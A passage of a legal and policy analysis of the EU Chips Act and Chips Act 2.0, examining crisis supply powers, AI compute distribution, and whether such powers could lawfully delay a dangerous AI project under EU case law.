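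The European Court of Auditors reviewed these purchases in 2022. It found that the EU had assembled a broad range of vaccine candidates but had started buying later than the United Kingdom and the United States. When deliveries fell short in early 2021, the Commission had limited leverage over the manufacturers because most of the contracts it had signed in 2020 contained no specific provisions for supply disruptions. The Commission sued one manufacturer, AstraZeneca. The auditors found that the EU was better able to secure its objectives in later contracts.

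The Commission would probably have less bargaining power when buying accelerators than it had when buying vaccines in 2020. The vaccine companies did not know whether their products would work, so they valued advance money and guaranteed customers, and governments were by far their most important buyers. The designer of a sold-out accelerator already has customers willing to pay in advance, and European governments account for a small part of its sales. A promise to buy 100,000 units might still interest a smaller designer that wants a large public customer.

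Under the vaccine agreement, member states also promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. Article 27 contains no such promise and leaves other procurement procedures unaffected. Freshfields expects common purchasing to stop governments from competing with one another, but a government could join the common purchase and also place its own, higher bid unless the purchasing agreement rules this out.

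Chips Act 2.0 would carry over the rules on common purchasing almost word for word as Article 43. Member states could still buy chips together as a precaution after an alert, without a Council vote. They would run that procurement themselves under the ordinary EU directives (Article 37(3)).

### Required stockpiles without a crisis

Article 32 of the proposed Chips Act 2.0 would give the European Commission a new power, usable without a crisis, to name "risk-prone" sectors and require them to take precautions. The Commission would first need evidence of supply-chain risks and would have to consult the Board. It could then publish guidance on assessing those risks and recommend measures such as buying from two suppliers. It could impose binding measures for specified chip products only if it concluded that the sector had not adequately adopted the necessary measures.

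The binding measures could cover risk assessments, chip procurement, dual sourcing, stockpiling and more diverse supplies. The Council would not vote on them. The Commission could withdraw the risk-prone label once the sector had dealt with the risks, but the proposal sets no end date.

Data centres are an obvious candidate for required stockpiles. The Commission could choose from the thirteen critical sectors or from its separate list of ten industries, which includes "Datacentres, cloud and AI". The list also includes carmaking, which cannot trigger the crisis stage but could still have to build up stocks. The memory shortage might serve as evidence for the Commission's assessment, since Article 32 mentions repeated disruptions as one possible basis for it.

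The proposal separates designation from mandatory measures, and a sector that follows the recommendations can avoid the mandatory stage. A summary on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, presents the two as a single step. The proposal also mentions supply-chain mapping only in the guidance, while the summary lists it among the measures the Commission could require.

The proposal does not set the size of a stock, specify whether cloud companies, data-centre owners or their suppliers would have to hold it, or explain when the holder could use the chips. The Commission would have to settle these points in an implementing act, and Article 32 does not specify which committee procedure would apply.

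Enforcement also looks weak, because the chapter on penalties sets no fine for ignoring a stockpiling or dual-sourcing requirement. Public buyers could ask bidders for a risk assessment, which gives a cloud company with government customers some reason to comply. An AI developer that sells only to private customers would have less reason, unless member states enforced the requirement through their own laws.

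### Would data centres hold more chips or fewer?

A stockpile rule would probably make data centres hold more chips. Suppose the Commission required operators to keep spare accelerators equal to 10% of those installed. The company in the example, with 50,000 accelerators running, would need 5,000 spares, which would cost €150 million at €30,000 each.

If the company could buy the spares on top of its existing order, it would own 5,000 more accelerators than planned. If the designer had none left to sell, the company would have to set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 on order and install only 45,000. That would slow its expansion but would not affect the accelerators already running. The company would still own every chip, and Article 32 does not let any authority take the reserve or assign it to another user.

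The cost of idle chips would grow quickly in an expanding industry. The Cloud and AI Development Act, a companion proposal, aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). That implies growth of about 17% to 25% a year. If the number of accelerators grew at the same rate, a 10% reserve would equal five to seven months of growth. Accelerators also lose value as faster ones appear, so operators would probably ask the Commission to limit the requirement to memory, power chips and other parts needed for repairs.

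Stockpiling would also add to demand during a shortage. If every data centre in Europe had to build up a reserve of memory at once, scanner manufacturers would find it even harder to buy any. The Commission could limit this effect by phasing in the requirement or waiting until supply improved. If it instead required makers of medical equipment to stockpile, they would compete with data centres for the same memory, and AI companies might get somewhat less. This effect would probably be small, because AI companies have greater purchasing power.

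Dual sourcing would change which accelerators a data centre buys more than how many. The guidance would have to cover buying from at least one "domestic" supplier, but American companies would count as domestic, as they would for the supply-chain platform. An operator could therefore buy from two American designers, Nvidia and AMD. Both rely on TSMC to make their leading accelerators, so a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt supply from both. Developers would also have to adapt software written for one company's chips before it ran well on the other's.

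"Procurement of semiconductors" is the vaguest measure and has the most potential to limit AI companies. A government could make only a weak case that it allows the Commission to cap data centres' purchases so that other industries can get enough memory, because Article 32 concerns measures that a risk-prone sector takes against its own supply risks, and a cap would make data centres' supply less secure. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by defining the measure more narrowly, or they could deliberately turn it into a power to ration purchases.

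## How much of an AI project's hardware is within the EU's reach?

The EU's crisis powers do not reach most of a frontier AI project's hardware. The factories that make its accelerators are mainly in East Asia, and the largest data centres that run them are in the United States. None of the three powers applies to a chip once its buyer has received it.

### From design to rental

The table follows an accelerator through nine stages. The last column applies the 2023 Act during a crisis stage.

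| Stage | Where, and main firms | Crisis powers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly the United States: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Information requests to design teams in the EU; common purchasing if the designer agrees to sell |
| Lithography equipment | The Netherlands: ASML | Information requests; probably no priority-rated orders |
| Fabrication | Mostly Taiwan: TSMC | Common purchasing, by agreement; information requests only to companies established in the EU |
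| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly South Korea: SK Hynix and Samsung; also Micron, a US company | As for fabrication |
| Packaging | Mostly Taiwan: TSMC and ASE | As for fabrication |
| Server assembly | Asia and North America: Foxconn, Quanta, Dell | None over finished servers |
| Import | EU ports and airports: server makers and freight companies | None |
| Installation | Data centres: operators such as Nscale and Mistral | None |
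| Cloud rental | Mostly US companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | None |

Priority-rated orders are the only power that can change a factory's queue, and they do not clearly apply to the accelerator at any of these stages. They could delay less important server parts, such as power chips from Dresden. Common purchasing covers more of the supply chain but requires a willing seller.

The crisis-stage powers no longer apply by the time the hardware reaches Europe. If a shipment of 1,000 servers for an AI company lands at Rotterdam, the Commission may later see it in customs data, but the Chips Act does not let anyone hold the shipment or redirect it to a hospital.

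### The Dutch lithography machines

Lithography is the one stage where a European company dominates. ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced lithography machines. The European Commission calls EUV a "strategic chokepoint" and considers it essential for manufacturing at and below the 7-nanometre node, which includes current AI accelerators. Older deep ultraviolet machines can reach about 7 nanometres by patterning the same layer several times.

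ASML's machines are a real bottleneck, but the Chips Act gives the Commission no means of cutting off their supply. Even if the Commission could order ASML to deliver its next machine to a German factory first, which is doubtful, TSMC would get its own machine later and meanwhile keep making accelerators on those it already has. An order to supply one customer does not forbid ASML to supply another. A government would need an export control to do that.

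Even a complete ban on new machines would work slowly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which provides the numbers behind a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031. In theory, these could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 for AI compute that draws 780 to 870 gigawatts (GW) of power. The compute it projects is less than half of that. A ban would therefore slow the growth of AI compute over several years, and it would affect every developer that buys advanced chips, whether or not its project was dangerous.

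### Europe's share of AI compute

The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) puts the EU's share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at around 5%, compared with roughly 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Europe 2031 also assumes about 5%, but for a wider Europe that includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share may be somewhat lower.

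Counts of individual sites are less certain than the agreement on 5% suggests. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts operating capacity at the beginning of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents in Europe and roughly 1.4 million in the United States. The unit is based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, lists four US sites that together held about 1.4 million by then. The RAND count therefore probably omits many American sites, and it may omit European ones too.

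Europe is building AI compute quickly, but so are other regions. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030 if all confirmed and likely projects go ahead, against at least 19.4 million in the United States. Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI compute will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, with Europe's share rising to 8% in 2028 and then falling back to slightly above 5%.

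Those forecasts rely heavily on announcements. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) discusses the same mapping of projects but puts France's capacity at 2.4 GW in 2031, or 35.3% of the continent's total, which implies only about 7 GW for all of Europe. The ten largest projects account for more than half of the planned capacity, so cancelling a few of them would lower the total considerably.

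### The largest AI sites in the EU

No complete public list exists, and ordinary cloud data centres may contain AI chips that nobody has counted. The table shows three large sites with published chip numbers. The numbers come from Nscale (2026), the British company that owns the chips at Sines; the law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks that financed Mistral's chips; and *Giant Data Center Up and Running in Munich* (2026), by Germany's trade promotion agency, GTAI.

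| Site | Owner or developer | Users | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft and its customers | Over 12,600 |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | Mistral | Mistral and its customers | 13,800 |
| Munich | Deutsche Telekom, Nvidia, SAP and others | Businesses, researchers, public institutions | Nearly 10,000 |

Mistral, a French AI developer, is the main example of a company that trains its own models in the EU. The trade publication w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes Bruyères-le-Châtel as an existing 40-megawatt (MW) training site. Nvidia reports that Mistral's first deployment is running on 18,000 Nvidia systems. The site and the deployment may share some of the same chips, so adding them together could count those chips twice.

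A site larger than all three may already be open. In August 2026, Euronews' *Allemagne* (2026) reported that an €11 billion AI data centre, one of the biggest in Europe, had opened in Brandenburg. The Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, had announced an €11 billion site there the year before. The EU also part-owns the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. Public bodies already decide who may use it, so they do not need a crisis law to change its priorities.

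According to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*, the Sines site has about 32,000 H100-equivalents now and could have 472,000 by the third quarter of 2027, when a second building opens. Euronews reports that the cloud company Nebius plans a 240 MW site near Lille and another in Lappeenranta, Finland, that customers could use from 2027.

Some of the biggest European sites are outside the EU. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* puts a site in southern Norway at 51,000 H100-equivalents and names OpenAI as a possible user. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that a site in the north will have 265,000 by the end of 2026. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), but an EU regulation binds it only after a separate decision adds that regulation to the EEA Agreement.

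The company in the running example would be large by European standards. At Sines, one accelerator counts for about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If the company's 50,000 installed accelerators were of the same type, they would amount to about 127,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the RAND report counted in all of Europe at the start of 2026. That would still be less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest American site.

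### Where the leading developers train

That American site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's current list. The five largest AI data centres on the list are all in the United States. The leading developers use these and similar sites:

- OpenAI uses Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas (1,019,000 H100-equivalents), and Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin.
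- Anthropic uses Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana (818,000), as well as Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.
- Google DeepMind uses Google's own data centres, including several in Nebraska, Iowa and Ohio.
- Meta uses its own Prometheus site in Ohio (770,000).
- SpaceXAI uses Colossus 2, which it owns.

Epoch AI records who uses a site, but not which model is training there. Developers also use such sites for experiments and for serving customers, and several workloads may share one building. The estimates are also imprecise. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its figure for a site's computing power supply is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Neither caveat changes the geographic comparison, because the gap between Sines and Abilene is more than thirtyfold.

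Ownership of AI compute is as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When an EU company rents accelerators, their owner is therefore likely to be American, even if the data centre is in Portugal or Germany.

A project could also divide its work between countries. Distributed training lets data centres far apart work together on one model, and Andersson Lipcsey and Negele found that it has matured rapidly since 2023. They see it as a way for Europe to pool its small clusters. It could also help a developer that loses capacity in one EU country replace it elsewhere, if the developer can find the chips.

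### Why the powers stop at delivery

Legislators wrote the Chips Act after manufacturers ran out of new chips. AI accelerators that were already installed would seldom have helped those manufacturers. A maker of hospital scanners, for example, cannot replace a missing control chip with a processor from an AI server. To relieve that kind of shortage, the Commission has to influence which chips factories make next and who receives them.

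Under the Act's wording, a priority-rated order binds only the producer. The producer might fill it from finished stock in its warehouse, but after delivery the chips belong to the customer and the producer can no longer redirect them. The Act has no equivalent order for the customer.

Taking the machines from their owner would also require legal protections that the Chips Act lacks. Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows authorities to take people's possessions only in the public interest, under conditions laid down by law, and with fair compensation paid in good time. The Act's crisis chapter contains neither such conditions nor a compensation scheme.

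Cloud rental adds another difficulty. At Sines, Start Campus runs the site, Nscale owns the chips, Microsoft uses them, and Microsoft's customers buy services that run on them. To stop one customer's training run, an authority would have to order the company that controls that customer's access, most likely Microsoft, to cut it off. But computing time is a service, not a semiconductor, so the Commission cannot use a priority-rated order to reassign it. If Microsoft cut off a customer merely because the Commission asked, the Act's exemption from contractual liability would not protect Microsoft.

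### How soon would a supply cut slow the project?

Suppose someone managed to stop every new delivery to the company, the best case for the worried government. The company would lose the 50,000 accelerators on order, but a training run already under way on the installed machines would finish on time.

Losing the entire order would delay the company's next model by a little over three months if it had planned a run of 100 days on 100,000 accelerators, because the same run would take about 200 days on 50,000. The company could also train a smaller model on schedule or improve its methods so that it needed less computing.

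A project that receives no new chips falls further behind over time because its competitors keep expanding. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year. The computing power of the largest single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The table compares a project that receives no new chips with one that started at the same size and kept growing.

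| Time since the last delivery | Size relative to a project growing 2.2-fold a year | Size relative to a project doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 55% |
| 1 year | 45% | 30% |
| 2 years | 21% | 9% |

About seven to eleven months after deliveries stopped, a complete cut would thus leave the project at half the size it would otherwise have reached. If an authority intervened at the start of fabrication, chips further along the production line would first keep arriving for several months.

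Wear would add little in the first years. Assuming 5% of the accelerators failed each year, the company would still have 47,500 after one year and about 45,100 after two. Servers can keep working beyond the five or six years over which cloud companies commonly write them off. Obsolescence is the greater problem. AI World expects most of the AI compute of 2026 to be outdated for training large models by 2031.

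The company could also rent hardware that it cannot buy. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, so a well-funded project can bid for machines that other companies already own. Epoch AI also thinks the leading developers could take a much larger share of the total over the next few years. If they do, renting may become harder, and their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world's factories make.

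A priority-rated order would normally cause a delay rather than a complete cut, and the effect would be far smaller. If all 50,000 accelerators arrived three weeks late, the company would lose:

50,000 × 21 = 1.05 million accelerator-days

That is about 3% of the 36.5 million accelerator-days that 100,000 machines provide in a year. The company would notice the loss but could offset much of it by postponing less important work.

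Supply cuts may also become less effective over time. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in world AI compute will slow to about 1.25-fold a year by 2031. A project growing at that rate would still have 80% of its expected compute after a year without new chips.

### The factory planned for the 2030s

The EU's reach over accelerator production could increase if the leading-edge factory planned under Chips Act 2.0 is built. In its proposal, the European Commission promised to give this strategic project the highest priority under its Competitiveness Coordination Tool, a mechanism for aligning EU and national investment. The plant would make and package leading-edge chips and assemble chiplets, small dies that work together as one processor.

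The pilot production that the Commission suggests for 2030 to 2033 would mainly show that a process works, and volume production usually follows later. Europe 2031 projects about 370 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2031, more than ten times the roughly 30 GW at the start of 2026. Most of the chips providing that compute would have come from factories that the Commission cannot command.

A modest plant could still matter to an individual buyer. Suppose it processed 1,000 wafers a month, with 50 working dies on each wafer and two dies in each accelerator:

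1,000 × 50 ÷ 2 = 25,000 accelerators a month

Two months of that output would fill the example company's order, although a new plant's share of working dies is often much lower. A priority-rated order for one month's output would delay the company's delivery by a month.

Even with the plant, Europe would still have to import high-bandwidth memory for accelerators unless another project supplied it. A priority-rated order could then put a buyer first in line for processors but leave it waiting for memory from South Korea.

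## Could the powers be turned against a dangerous AI project?

The crisis powers could delay a dangerous AI project during a real chip shortage, but only as a side effect of supplying somebody else. The Commission could not lawfully make the delay longer than the shortage required.

There is still a serious case for trying. Suppose a shortage hits hospitals and electricity grids just as a government becomes alarmed about an AI project. The Council activates the crisis stage because of the shortage, and the Commission issues priority-rated orders to a plant that also supplies the project. The legal case rests on missing hospital equipment, so nobody has to prove that the AI model is dangerous. As Freshfields put it, "ordinary" customers "must yield" to a priority-rated order, so the AI company cannot pay more to keep its place. A government without a suitable AI law might value even a few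 months' delay, which it could use to test the model or pass such a law.

Without a real shortage the plan fails at the start, since the Council cannot activate the crisis stage.

### One shortage, from alert to delivery

Suppose it is 2029, and the first plants that must accept priority-rated orders are running. One of them, in Germany, makes a million of one type of power chip each month. Half go to a server maker in Czechia, which is building servers with the 50,000 accelerators the AI company has ordered. If each accelerator needs 40 of these chips, the server maker can equip 12,500 accelerators a month and finish in four months. The accelerators come from Taiwan and arrive on time.

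| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A fire destroys an Asian factory that makes the same power chip. The German authority alerts the Commission. |
| 10 | The European Semiconductor Board holds an extraordinary meeting. |
| 20 | A security agency warns its government that the AI company's next model could help terrorists build biological weapons. |
| 40 | The Commission proposes activation. It has evidence that makers of ventilators and grid controllers cannot get the chip, and that hospitals and grid operators are waiting for repairs. |
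| 55 | The Council activates the crisis stage for twelve months. |
| 100 | After hearing the German plant and consulting the Board, the Commission orders it to supply those makers with 1.2 million chips over four months. |
| 220 | The plant delivers the last priority chips and returns to its normal schedule. |

This timetable is optimistic because it assumes that the Commission collects its evidence in weeks, that 15 governments agree quickly, and that the plant already makes exactly the chip the hospitals' suppliers need.

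The priority-rated order takes 300,000 chips a month away from the plant's other customers. The AI company's loss depends on which customers' orders the plant delays. The last column compares the lost computing time with what 100,000 accelerators provide in a year.

| Whom the plant delays | Accelerators missing on day 220 | Delay of the last accelerator | Computing time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the server maker | 30,000 | 72 days | 8% |
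| All customers equally | 15,000 | 36 days | 3% |
| Only other customers | 0 | None | None |

The last row may be the most realistic, because a plant has good reason to protect a customer that buys half its output. Even in the first row, the company keeps its 50,000 installed accelerators running throughout and eventually receives the other 50,000. The server maker can also try to buy power chips elsewhere, although the fire has made them scarce.

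A European plant for AI chips or memory would give the Commission more influence. Mondaq's *Chips Are Down* lists both products among the priority areas for strategic projects under Chips Act 2.0.

### Supplying hospitals is not the same as blocking a customer

None of the three powers lets the Commission forbid a delivery. Once the German plant has set aside 300,000 chips a month for the priority-rated order, it may sell the other 700,000 to anyone, including the server maker. Article 24(3) comes closest to a ban, letting the Board assess the effect of "protective measures" under a separate EU regulation on exports. Such measures might stop chips from leaving the EU, but they would not stop a German plant from supplying a factory in Czechia.

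The size of the order is also limited. Article 24(2) confines the measures to what is necessary to deal with serious disruptions in critical sectors. To hold back all 50,000 accelerators for the four months, the Commission would have to take the server maker's entire supply:

50,000 × 40 = 2 million chips

The makers of ventilators and grid controllers need only 1.2 million chips. Ordering the other 800,000 would only keep them from the AI company, so the Commission could not justify it.

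The powers are also temporary. Once other factories have replaced the lost output, the Council can no longer prolong the crisis stage, and the priority-rated orders lapse when it ends, even though the AI model would be just as dangerous. The AI company might therefore wait for the order to lapse rather than fight it.

The Commission has the most freedom when it chooses which plant gets an order. Suppose a second recognised plant makes the same chip, mainly for car companies, and could supply the hospitals just as quickly and cheaply, but the Commission picks the first because that will also delay the AI project. The order is no larger than necessary, and the hospitals get the same chips. But under Article 26(5), the Commission must consider the plant's legitimate aims and the cost of changing production, and the article does not mention what the plant's other customers do with their chips.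 The Commission must also consider the "circumstances of the case", and could argue that these include the danger. That argument is weak because the Act is about supply, and officials would be tempted to give some other reason for their choice.

### Data centres could ask for priority too

Cloud and data-centre companies, like hospitals and grid operators, belong to critical sectors on the EU's list, which does not rank the sectors (Council of the European Union, 2022).

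If the fire left data centres unable to repair failed servers, the server maker could itself ask the Commission for priority. It would have a good case for spare parts but a poor one for the AI company's new training machines. Still, any chips it received for repairs would free other chips for expansion.

If data centres really are short of chips, the Commission would need a reason to help hospitals and not data centres. Greater harm to patients would be a good reason, but one data-centre customer training dangerous models would not be, because that has nothing to do with how badly the sector needs chips.

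### Misuse of powers

Under Article 263 TFEU, the EU courts can annul an act of the Council or the Commission for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or of rules for applying them, or misuse of powers. Misuse of powers means using a lawful power for the wrong purpose. The idea comes from the French administrative law concept of *détournement de pouvoir*.

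Under the Court's test, as summarised by the legal database Lexploria, a challenger needs "objective, relevant and consistent evidence" that the authority's "exclusive or main purpose" was to achieve something other than its stated aim or to evade a procedure that the Treaty prescribes for the situation. Showing that the authority had a secondary motive is not enough.

In *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), Spain challenged a new support scheme for cotton farmers before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court rejected Spain's claim that the Council had misused its powers. It still annulled the cotton rules as disproportionate, because the Council had not shown that it considered basic facts such as labour costs when it judged whether cotton growing would remain profitable.

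A case brought by companies is closer to the AI scenario. Ramondín, a manufacturer in the Basque Country, accused the Commission of using its control over state aid to harmonise taxes, which that power does not allow. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the main-purpose test in 2004, and the company lost because it could not prove that tax harmonisation was the Commission's real aim.

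Poland made a similar argument against a regulation that lets the EU withhold budget money from countries that breach the rule of law. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (Case C‑157/21, 2022), it alleged misuse of powers because the Treaties already contain a separate procedure for such breaches. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the entire action. An important reason was that the regulation applies only if a breach affects the EU budget, or seriously risks doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. A priority-rated order needs a comparable link to the chip shortage.

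These defeats are typical. Bustillo Bolado (2021) studied the doctrine of misuse of powers in several European countries and in the two European courts, and concluded that it is an important achievement of the rule of law but has limited practical effect.

In this scenario, the AI company would probably lose too, because the fire is real, the hospitals need the chips, and the order matches their needs. If some officials are also pleased that the order delays the AI project, that does not make it unlawful. But the worried government gains nothing from the security warning, because the Commission would have issued the same order without it.

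The company's chances improve if the warning changed the decision. Suppose a draft order for 1.2 million chips became an order for 2 million the day after the security agency briefed the Commission. The change would be hard to hide, because all 27 governments have seats on the Board, a representative of the European Parliament attends as an observer, and the Commission must explain its reasons to Parliament and the Council. A letter from a national minister who wanted to stop the model would be weaker evidence, since it would show the minister's purpose but not necessarily the Commission's.

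Spain's case suggests that the company's lawyers should argue proportionality first. They would then only have to show that the hospitals did not need the extra 800,000 chips, without having to prove the officials' motives.

### Who could sue, and would it be in time?

The German plant can challenge the order because the Commission addressed it to the plant. The company's home country could also sue, since a member state does not have to show that an act affects it. Both have two months to sue. A company would start in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts.

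The AI company faces a harder test. Anyone challenging a decision addressed to someone else must normally show "direct and individual concern". The Commission would object that the order did not affect the company directly, since the plant decided whom to delay and the company is not the plant's customer. The company could rely on *Piraiki-Patraiki v Commission* (1985), in which Greek exporters challenged a Commission decision that allowed France to restrict imports of cotton yarn. The Court considered it purely theoretical that France might not use the permission, and let exporters sue if they had already signed contracts for the period of the restrictions. The server maker, which has a contract with the plant, fits that precedent better than the AI company does.

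The server maker could also challenge the order through the national courts by suing the plant for late delivery. The plant would cite the priority-rated order in its defence, and the server maker could then argue that the order was invalid. The national court could not annul the order, but it could refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice.

A judgment would probably come too late to save the deliveries, because cases in the General Court often take more than a year and the plant would finish the priority-rated order in four months. The company could still seek compensation from the EU under Article 340 TFEU, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach caused it damage.

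To stop the order sooner, a challenger would have to ask for interim relief under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU. The judge would require three things:

- a serious argument that the order is unlawful;
- urgency, meaning that the challenger would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment;
- a balance of interests that favours suspension.

The AI company would struggle to prove urgency. EU judges usually regard financial loss as reparable, because a court can award money later, unless the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its position in the market. A delay of 72 days is unlikely to bankrupt a company that can afford 100,000 accelerators. The company could argue, with some reason in such a fast-moving market, that a lost lead in AI could never be regained, but it would need detailed proof. It would find it even harder to show that the balance of interests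 was in its favour, because hospitals would be waiting for ventilators. A small plant that might close because of the order would have a much better chance.

### Freedom to conduct a business and the right to property

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property in Article 17. Article 52(1) permits limits on these rights if the limits have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU promised in recital 71 of the Chips Act that any limit arising from the Act would meet those conditions. The Commission left out that promise when it rewrote the recital for Chips Act 2.0, as the text published by the Council shows. The omission should make no legal difference, since the Charter applies anyway.

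Article 16 gives the plant and its customers only moderate protection. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that forced a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let competitors show short extracts in their news programmes. The broadcaster could charge no more than the cost of providing access, which was practically nothing. The Court reasoned that authorities may limit the freedom to conduct a business in many ways for the public interest. A priority-rated order at a fair price, for the sake of hospitals, looks at least as easy to defend.

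The right to property would give the AI company little help. It does not protect a business opportunity, such as the hope of releasing a model before a competitor. A delivery contract is a stronger basis for a claim, since it has a value and is enforceable. But a priority-rated order only postpones delivery, so the company would have to show that the delay was disproportionate. That would be difficult with a delay of ten weeks and much easier if the Commission renewed the orders for years, delaying the same customer each time.

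An order aimed openly at the AI company would be more vulnerable in court. It would have no basis in the Act, so it would fail the first condition of Article 52(1) before the judges weighed the company's rights against public safety. Protecting people from biological weapons is a legitimate aim, and a legislature could write a law for it, with its own conditions and a right to be heard for the company concerned. The Chips Act gives the company no such right, since the Commission has to hear only the plant's operator.

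### How much freedom do courts allow in an emergency?

A defender of the plan would reply that judges rarely overrule political decisions in a crisis. The best evidence is the 2017 case on the Council's 2015 decision to relocate up to 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Slovakia and Hungary, which had voted against the decision, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul it as procedurally flawed, unsuitable and unnecessary. The court dismissed both actions entirely.

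The judges gave the Council wide discretion. EU institutions need it when a measure involves complex assessments, particularly political ones, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Slovak Republic and Hungary v Council of the European Union* (2017). PILA's *CJEU dismisses actions brought by Slovakia and Hungary* (2017) adds that a challenger must show that the assessment was manifestly incorrect on the information available at the time. Few people had been relocated by the time of the ruling, but the judges blamed this largely on governments that had refused to cooperate. The legal scholar Başak Çalı, interviewed in the Hertie School's *2 questions for Basak Cali*, considered the outcome uncontroversial because the Council has discretion over what counts as an emergency and how to respond.

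The reply is convincing on the shortage. If the Council concludes that missing power chips endanger hospitals, a court is unlikely to substitute its own view, even if the shortage later proves milder than ministers feared. The same is probably true of a dispute over whether the hospitals needed 1.2 million chips or 1.1 million.

It is much less convincing as a defence of using the order against the AI project. The relocation decision rested on a Treaty article that allows the Council to adopt "provisional measures" in a migration emergency without listing them, so the Council could create a relocation scheme. The Chips Act lists three powers, and the Commission cannot use its discretion to add a fourth. The Council had also relied on detailed migration statistics and openly pursued the aim for which the power was granted. A Commission that cited hospitals while targeting an AI company would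 have neither advantage. In Spain's case, the Court annulled the cotton rules despite the Council's wide discretion, because the Council had neglected relevant facts.

Judicial deference would therefore protect an honest order, even if the government welcomed the delay it caused the AI company. It might also protect a slightly generous estimate of what hospitals need. That could add days or weeks to the delay, but a government that wanted to stop the project would need far more.

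### Is compute a workable brake on AI?

Even a government that accepted these limits would want to know whether taking chips away from an AI project makes it safer. Researchers disagree.

Supporters of controlling compute base their case on the fact that chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues (2024), proposed that cloud companies help regulators by keeping records of large customers, checking what they report and cutting off those that break the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, went further. It set out a draft treaty that would cap the size of training runs and place large clusters of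 AI chips under monitoring. The researchers also wanted to restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods could make a limit on chips ineffective.

That problem is central to the sceptics' case. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because newer small models often outperform older, much larger ones. Toby Ord noted in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, so a rule that covers only training could miss much of what makes a model capable. Hooker and Ord were mainly discussing legal thresholds for training, but for the same reasons, the effect of a supply cut is also harder to predict.

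Efficiency gains could cancel out the delay in the scenario. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by about 8% in a month, as much as the AI company loses over a year in the worst case above. The pace may have changed since 2023, but it would have to slow a great deal for a ten-week delay to become a serious obstacle.

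Whether this matters depends on what the government fears. If it fears that the company will overtake all its competitors, losing chips sets the company back, because its competitors keep their hardware and also benefit from better methods. If it fears that the model will become able to help terrorists build biological weapons, the model only has to reach a fixed level of ability, and better methods can get it there on the 50,000 accelerators the company already has.

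The supporters' proposals also require powers that the Chips Act does not contain. They would have cloud companies cut customers off from machines already installed, and would cap training whether or not chips are scarce. It is unclear whether anyone has publicly proposed using the Chips Act against a dangerous AI project. Freshfields did not consider the possibility in its analysis of the crisis rules, and treated AI data centres as one of many users of chips.

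## Which other emergency powers reach what the Chips Act does not?

The AI Act comes closest to what the worried government wants, because it lets the Commission take a dangerous model off the EU market without showing that there is a chip shortage. Four other instruments go further than the Chips Act in some respect: a general EU law on emergencies, EU export restrictions, a proposed law on cloud services and data centres, and the US Defense Production Act. None of these EU instruments clearly lets the Commission halt a training run on machines a company already has.

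| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Who can be bound | Can it forbid? | Data centres or models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Sudden crisis that severely disrupts the single market | Council, then Commission | Companies that accept a priority request | Only governments' trade barriers | Cloud services, through purchases and recommendations |
| Export rules for shortages | Shortage of an essential product | Commission | Exporters | Yes, exports from the EU | Only equipment leaving the EU |
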